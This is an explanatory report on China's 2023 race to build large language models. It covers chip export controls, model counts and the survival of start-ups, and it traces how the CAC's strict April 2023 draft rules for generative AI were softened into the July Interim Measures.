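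Open-weight models lowered the cost of entry. A developer can copy only the architecture (the network's design) and train it from scratch on its own data, but it is far cheaper to take the finished parameters and train them a little further. Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, became the usual starting point. Baichuan and Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI both used its architecture. Lee, a former head of Google China, had himself warned against relying on open models. In China Daily's *中国人工智能大模型呈现蓬勃发展态势* (2023), he called them "a ceiling that limits Chinese companies" and added that their foreign owners might cut off access.

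City governments helped too, but mostly after the first wave. A conference sponsored by a Beijing district in March included pledges of support for large models. The city's formal measures followed on 30 May and included plans for two public computing centres, according to KrASIA's *China’s Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage*. By early July Shanghai and Shenzhen had also announced support. Local governments later gave start-ups vouchers that typically covered 20 to 50 per cent of computing costs. Shenzhen was the most generous, with vouchers that could total 500 million yuan a year.

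Sources disagree about how far the state directed the contest. Colville describes it as "carefully coordinated and encouraged by the state". MERICS found that chipmakers received the heaviest support, while model developers mostly benefited from favourable conditions. The MERICS account fits the spring of 2023 better, since Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime all presented their models before Beijing issued its measures.

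### The shortage of chips

All these companies needed processors that the United States had restricted on 7 October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The export controls barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the chips most developers wanted for training large models. China had few alternatives. The Taiwanese brokerage Fubon Securities estimated that 95 per cent of the country's large data centres ran on Nvidia chips, according to The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023).

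The rules depended largely on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. This speed matters because training splits the work among hundreds or thousands of processors that must continually share results, and slow connections leave them waiting part of the time. Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with connections slow enough to stay below the limit.

The substitutes worked fairly well. Industry experts quoted in Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 per cent longer on some AI tasks and to double some costs. It was still better than what Chinese companies already had. Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. Wang Xiaochuan thought the chips would not hold China back, but Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, expected the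 gap in computing power to widen as models grew.

Estimates of how many chips a company needed varied widely:

- Analysts at the bank UBS thought that training the model behind ChatGPT took 5,000 to 10,000 A100s, according to Tom's Hardware.
- Yin Qi, the chief executive of the AI company Megvii, put the minimum for a large GPT-type model at 10,000 A100s and 2 billion yuan of hardware.
- The research firm TrendForce, cited by Pan, in *Tech war*, estimated that a company might need more than 30,000 to turn a GPT model into a commercial product.

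TMTPost reported, without giving a source, that only 40,000 A100s were available in China for training large models. By Yin's figure, that was enough for four companies.

These estimates seem to have covered much more than a single training run. Zhipu trained GLM-130B, a model on the scale of GPT-3, in 58 days on 768 A100s. At the same efficiency, 10,000 A100s would have taken less than five days. A company needed thousands of chips if it wanted to run many experiments, build something larger or serve millions of users.

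A small model needed far fewer. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training ChatGLM-6B took

6 × 6.2 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens ≈ 3.7 × 10²² operations.

That is about 430 petaFLOP/s-days, roughly an eighth of the compute used to train GLM-130B. Zhipu's 768 chips could have done it in about a week. The shortage therefore limited how many companies could approach GPT-4 but did little to limit how many could release a model.

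Large companies bought as many chips as they could. In August 2023 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people, reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year at a cost of $1 billion. They had also bought $4 billion worth of processors for 2024, according to the summary in Malay Mail (2023). On 17 October the United States tightened its export rules, and Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) concluded that the new rules appeared to cover the A800 and H800. Companies with stockpiles had time to adapt. 01.AI, for example, had enough chips for about 18 months.

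### What the figure of 79 counted

The best-known count of Chinese models came from a report released at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 28 May 2023. Two research bodies under the Ministry of Science and Technology led the work, which used public information and found 79 large models with more than one billion parameters. The count was incomplete, according to the accompanying announcement. Thirty-eight models came from Beijing and 20 from Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen.

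The threshold for the count was low, at one billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and even the small ChatGLM-6B had six billion. The count also included more than chatbots. *人工智能大模型蓬勃发展* (谷, 2023) lists language, vision and mixed models, as well as specialised ones for drug development, satellite images and weather. English-language coverage obscured this. *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020* (Li and Baptista) described all 79 as language models.

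Their article also reports that Chinese organisations released two of the models in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first five months of 2023. At most 19 of the 79 could therefore have been responses to ChatGPT.

Not all 79 models were available as services that the public could use. Baidu still limited Ernie Bot to invited users when the report came out. More than half of the models were open source, so developers could download them, but they were not necessarily available as public chatbots.

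The total then rose quickly. Baidu's Robin Li cited a third-party report of 238 models by October 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu warns China’s AI models rush risks wasting resources* (2023). Xinhua reported a figure of 1,509 from the World AI Conference in July 2025, which also appears in China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). The table lists these with other counts.

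| Date | Total | Source of the count | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 79 | Science ministry institutes | Large models of all kinds, over one billion parameters |
| July 2023 | about 130 | CCID Consulting | Language models launched since 2019 |
| September 2023 | at least 130 | The brokerage CLSA | Language models, with dozens of industry models on top |
| October 2023 | 238 | Third-party report cited by Li | Language models |
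| June 2024 | about 50 | Triolo and Schaefer | Companies developing models |
| July 2025 | 1,509 | Xinhua, from the World AI Conference | Large models released to date |

These figures aren't directly comparable. CCID counted 64 launches in the first seven months of 2023, against the ministry institutes' 19 in the first five, so either launches accelerated sharply in June and July or CCID counted more generously. CCID also put China's share of the world's launches in those seven months at 67 per cent, while the institutes counted 19 in China and 18 in the United States. The number of companies is more informative than the number of models, because one company can release many versions. Even 50 companies was a lot compared with the handful that dominated in the United States. Colville cites an official estimate from March 2024 that about 100 of China's models were substantial enough to compete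 with ChatGPT.

### Waste or selection?

Li became the most prominent critic of the rush. "Constantly redeveloping foundational large models represents an enormous waste of social resources," he said in Shenzhen in November 2023, as quoted in *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’* (Confino, 2023). Li said that companies and even cities were stocking chips and building computing centres to train their own models from scratch. He argued that these models would be too small, and trained on too little data, to gain the abilities that made large ones useful. He said China needed a million applications rather than a hundred big models.

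Li was not neutral, since Baidu had released Ernie 4.0 a month earlier and wanted other companies to build on it. According to the South China Morning Post, he claimed in the same speech that developers used Ernie's programming interface more than those of 200 other models combined. He repeated the complaint at the World AI Conference in July 2024, but also said that foundation models had helped China catch up.

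In the spring of 2023, Zhou Hongyi, the chief executive of 360, told TMTPost that redundant development was not a problem because open-source technology was so widely available, and that companies with confidential data could have models of their own. Many investors expected competition to decide which models survived. Esme Pau, an analyst at Macquarie, predicted in September 2023 that only the companies "with the strongest capabilities" would survive. Yuan Hongwei, whose venture firm had backed Baichuan, expected two or three general models to dominate. Cheng (2024) reported in *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* that when the large companies began cutting prices in 2024, executives of leading start-ups argued that the price war would bring better models sooner.

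There is good evidence that the models duplicated one another. *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (林, 2023) quoted a model developer who found the dozen or so recent Chinese releases very similar. It also reported that SenseTime had only a little over ten customers for its large models. Tony Tung of the venture firm Gobi Partners said some investors already regretted investing at the peak.

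The evidence on chips also supports Li, though it suggests that others were mostly to blame. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarises Chinese reporting that AI computing centres used only about a third of their capacity in the first half of 2024. Many buyers had spread their chips across several sites or lacked the skill to link them. The problem was worst at centres run by local governments and state telecom operators, few of which were serious model builders. In 2023, model companies were paying well above Nvidia's official prices for the same kinds of chips. The rush did waste computing power, but much of the waste came from buyers who thought owning chips would pay for itself.

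### What became of the entrants

Light Year dropped out first. Wang Huiwen stepped back because of illness, and Meituan bought the company in mid-2023, months after he had announced it. Most others came under pressure later. In May 2024 the biggest companies cut prices so far that they were "almost giving away access" (Fortune, 2024), and smaller developers had little chance of recovering the cost of a new model.

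Training stopped on many of these models. According to Chinese reporting summarised by ChinaTalk, over 30 per cent of the 188 models approved by October 2024 had made no further progress after approval, work on nearly half had shifted to applications, and only about 10 per cent were still being actively trained. ChinaTalk warns that the original article gave no source for these figures. If they are roughly right, fewer than 20 serious contenders remained.

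Triolo and Schaefer named seven leading start-ups in June 2024: Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, 01.AI, StepFun and ModelBest. 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025 and concentrated on business applications. Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu had earned some of its money by selling a model together with eight Huawei processors, for $250,000 a year, to customers who wanted to keep their data in-house.

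The two large companies, Baidu and Alibaba, started with more customers. Baidu claimed 200 million Ernie Bot users in April 2024, and in May Alibaba said 90,000 businesses were using its Qwen models, which grew out of Tongyi Qianwen. Alibaba gained more influence among developers because it released many Qwen models with open weights, and MERICS found them regularly at the top of open-source rankings. In March 2025 five Chinese models were in the top 20 of Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which volunteers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max was tenth and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus was fourteenth.

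DeepSeek's R1 was sixth, ahead of every other Chinese model. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, but DeepSeek took no part in that year's publicised contest. It had far less money and computing power than Baidu or Alibaba, and its chief executive repeatedly said that a lack of computing power was holding it back. MERICS nevertheless credits the models DeepSeek released in late 2024 with making China a contributor to the cutting edge of the field. Investors who expected in 2023 that only a few strong companies would survive were largely right, but DeepSeek was not among the companies they were considering.

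## What did the April 2023 draft rules demand, and why were they softened?

The CAC published the draft Measures on 11 April 2023, less than a month after Baidu presented Ernie Bot, and took comments until 10 May. The draft would have made companies responsible for everything their chatbots generated and required all of it to be true. In July the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures, which kept the political limits on content but loosened several demands that developers could not practically meet.

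### What the draft required

Under Article 2, the draft applied to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. It put nearly all the duties on the "provider", the organisation or person offering the service. In the translation published as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), the main requirements were these:

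- Article 4: Output had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be "true and accurate". It could not contain false information, calls to subvert state power, ethnic hatred or anything that might upset the economic or social order.
- Article 5: The provider was responsible as the producer of whatever its model generated, even if it only let others use the model through a programming interface.
- Article 6: Before launch, the provider had to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithms in the registry.
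- Article 7: Training data had to come from lawful sources and infringe nobody's intellectual property. The provider also had to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".
- Article 9: Users had to give their real identity.
- Article 15: When prohibited output came to light, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, retrain the model so that it would not produce the same thing again.
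- Article 17: At the regulators' request, the provider had to disclose the source, size, type and quality of its training data, its rules for human labelling and its basic algorithms.
- Article 20: Existing laws on cybersecurity and data set the penalties. Where they were silent, regulators could issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,450 to $14,500).

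The deep synthesis rules had been in force for only three months and already covered generated text. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that the CAC wanted another text so soon because officials had designed the earlier rules around deepfakes. Labels are a sensible remedy for deepfakes but do much less about a chatbot's wrong or unwelcome answers. The earlier rules also covered only services provided over the internet, not software that ran offline. The CAC could write the new draft quickly because it reused tools from older rules, above all the algorithm registry.

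### The objections

Later in April, DigiChina published some of the best-known foreign reactions in *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, then on OpenAI's board, thought the data requirements would make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble large enough datasets. Zhipu's GLM-130B, for example, was trained on 400 billion tokens, which would take a person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break about 2,500 years to check.

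Toner also questioned the draft's liability rule for programming interfaces. If a company built a carelessly designed tutoring app on Baidu's model, Baidu would answer for the results. She wrote that the rule was simple but ignored the client company's choices. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, pointed out that developers of open-source models often do not fully disclose their training data. A start-up using such a model would have had to vouch for data it could not see.

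Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected to the draft's demand that generated content be true. Language models learn patterns from text that may or may not be accurate, and they have no separate way to tell. Chen added that the draft did not define truth. An answer can be correct in every detail and still mislead by omission.

Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that Chinese censorship had long relied on lists of forbidden words, but that a chatbot can discuss a forbidden event without using any of them. Companies would therefore have to train political compliance into the model itself, by selecting its data and having people rate its answers. If they overdid it, the answers would become too predictable to interest anyone. Triolo also doubted that the CAC had the technical skill to supervise this. There was some reason for doubt, since officials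 reportedly understood so little at their first meetings about the registry that company staff resorted to metaphors.

Chinese scholars raised similar objections, some of them at a seminar described in *A Red Flag?* (Abiri and Huang, 2023). Xu Ke, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that developers would struggle to establish that all their pre-training data was legal. Wang Liming, who helped draft China's civil code, argued that strict liability would hold back the technology. He proposed reducing a provider's liability for unavoidable technical flaws, as the law does for doctors. Other influential scholars supported preventive rules. The criminal law professor Liu Yanhong warned that ChatGPT could produce large amounts of false information that would be expensive to verify and might lead to social unrest.

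### What "safety" meant

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and in the draft it referred mainly to control of content. The draft's other concerns were personal data, discrimination and consumer protection, including a duty to keep users from becoming addicted.

Neither the draft nor the Interim Measures mentioned people losing control of an AI system. In 2021, an expert committee connected to the science ministry had recommended, in a set of general ethical norms, that humans keep control over AI, but the CAC did not turn those norms into duties for chatbot providers.

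### What changed in July

The table compares the draft with the final text, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Output | "True and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
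| Training data | Provider must ensure quality | "Effective measures" to increase quality |
| Security assessment and filing | All public services | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Real names | Required | No clause |
| Prohibited output | Filter, then retrain within three months | Stop, remove, retrain and report, with no deadline for retraining |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none | No separate fine |
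| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

Some of these changes mattered less than they seem to. Sun and Zeng argue that the Chinese wording of the draft had never covered research unless it led to a public service, so the exemption may only have clarified this. The deep synthesis rules still required users to give their real names. Other laws still allowed fines, including the Personal Information Protection Law, which set fines of up to a million yuan for companies that refused to correct a violation.

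The extra signatures were also partly routine. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) records that the CAC had also drafted its rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis alone, then brought in three other agencies for the first and two for the second. But six other agencies was more than usual, and they included the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which had signed neither of the earlier rules.

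The new wording on accuracy and data was a real concession. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe it as a shift from judging results to judging conduct. Providers no longer had to guarantee that their data was accurate, only to take effective steps to improve it. The final text also dropped the draft's ban on profiling users based on what they typed.

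Other provisions became stricter. Providers now had to report illegal content to the authorities. During inspections, they had to explain their training data and algorithms and give "necessary" technical and data support, which Sun and Zeng take to mean handing over the data and algorithms themselves. Article 20 required the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that broke the rules, although the Great Firewall had already been blocking ChatGPT for four months.

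### One false answer under both texts

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot when China's legislature will next meet. The chatbot replies that the government has cancelled the session because of unrest, which is false. Under the draft, the provider's duties would have run as follows:

1. Before launch, it would have submitted a security assessment, filed its algorithms and ensured that its training data was accurate.
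2. The answer would have broken Article 4 simply by being false. Because it described unrest, it might also have counted as upsetting social order.
3. The provider would have been responsible as the producer of the answer, even if the user had reached the model through another company's app.
4. Once it learned of the answer, it would have had to stop the model from generating it, filter similar answers and retrain the model within three months.
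5. If it refused, regulators could have suspended the service and fined it.

Under the Interim Measures, the provider still needs an assessment and a filing, since a chatbot that answers political questions can clearly influence public opinion. It is also still responsible as a producer of online content. But a wrong answer breaks the rules only if it belongs to a category that Chinese law prohibits, such as "fake and harmful information" or content that undermines social stability. A wrong date for the session probably does not, but an invented report of unrest probably does, and the provider would have to remove it promptly, correct the model and report the matter.

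Abiri and Huang doubted in 2023 that the softer wording would help companies much, because Chinese law often judges whether measures are "effective" by their results. The Hangzhou Internet Court took a different view in a December 2025 case described in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court found that providers need not guarantee accuracy but must take reasonable steps, such as warning users and applying the industry's usual safeguards. Sixth Tone reported that a user in such a case must prove both fault and actual harm.

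The court also held that providers have stricter duties for illegal content, so the ruling gives little protection to a company whose chatbot makes a political mistake. Accuracy is not a safe defence either, since ChatYuan's gloomy account of the Chinese economy in February 2023 could have been correct and still counted under the draft as content that might upset the economic order.

### Why the CAC gave way

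The objections are the best-documented explanation. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Megvii among the companies whose input appears to have influenced the final text. At least one change closely matches a published proposal. Seven Chinese scholars had suggested limiting the security assessment to services that could actually influence public opinion, and Article 17 of the Interim Measures does this. The CAC had their proposal before it decided, but the match does not prove that it took the idea from them.

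Private lobbying is harder to establish. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan write that large technology companies, particularly Baidu, "quietly lobbied" for changes. But they cite a Wall Street Journal article from 16 March 2023, almost four weeks before the draft came out, so it cannot be evidence of lobbying against the draft. Baidu probably did lobby, since it had a chatbot waiting for release, but the evidence is thin.

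Singer and Sheehan see the change as part of a longer cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control of technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. From 2020 to late 2022, confidence in Chinese AI and a growing economy encouraged a crackdown on technology companies. Then ChatGPT showed that American developers were ahead, the United States restricted chip sales, and China's economic growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The NDRC signed the Interim Measures second, after the CAC, which fits this account because Chinese agencies treat the order of signatures as a sign of influence.

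The weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT are well documented, but their effect on the text is inferred. The timing complicates this inference, because ChatGPT, the chip controls and the slowdown all came before April 2023, and the CAC still wrote a very strict draft. Singer and Sheehan explain this by saying that regulators at first followed their usual approach. The June unemployment figure came too late to matter, because the CAC had, according to Sun and Zeng, approved the final version internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after the comment period closed. Officials probably became willing to listen because of the economic pressure and then used the comments to decide what to change.

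In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, also discussed general AI. Abiri and Huang summarise its message as avoiding the technology's risks while still using it for economic and strategic growth. They read this as a turn towards caution, but it could equally have helped officials who wanted looser rules, because it endorsed growth as well. No published record connects the statement to any particular change in the rules.

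The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who had taken part in the debate over AI rules, made the case for loosening them in the title of her July 2023 analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Singer and Sheehan suggest that the CAC could also relax the rules because a chatbot gives each answer to one person, so an occasional forbidden remark about Taiwan does not spread as a viral post would.

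### Approvals and their effects

The first approvals came in late August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Baidu then opened Ernie Bot to the general public. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly received approval. The table shows how many services have completed the national filing since then. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Singer and Sheehan, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest total from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

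| Period | New services | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

Another 955 applications had registered with local CAC offices by the end of October 2026, through a separate procedure for applications that use a model that has already completed the national filing. This eased part of the problem Toner had raised about companies building on other companies' models, although the Interim Measures still count firms that offer a model through a programming interface as providers.

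Companies also learned more precisely what the CAC expected. In February 2024 a standards committee associated with the CAC published basic security requirements covering training data, models and the security assessment. Singer and Sheehan call these requirements "highly burdensome" but say they gave developers a clearer way to comply. CAC teams also audited models by asking them politically sensitive questions and checking how often the answers were acceptable. Triolo had predicted a similar arrangement, in which companies would train their models to comply and regulators would test the results.

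Scholars disagree about whether the rules slowed Chinese AI. Abiri and Huang argued in 2023 that they would, and that regulators probably wanted them to. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) argued instead that the Interim Measures helped the industry and offered the public little protection. The softening of the draft is hard to reconcile with a plan to slow the industry. Later events also count against Abiri and Huang's forecast. By 2025 Singer and Sheehan placed DeepSeek's R1 at the global frontier and described the period from late 2022 to early 2025 as one of relative loosening.

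The rules may still have held back Chinese AI, but nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. They most likely delayed public releases, because companies had to prepare assessments and wait for clearance. They probably delayed the training of new models less, because research that did not reach the public was exempt. Approval could even become an advantage for companies that completed the process. In the Hangzhou case, the court counted the chatbot's completed filing and security assessment as evidence that its provider had taken reasonable care.
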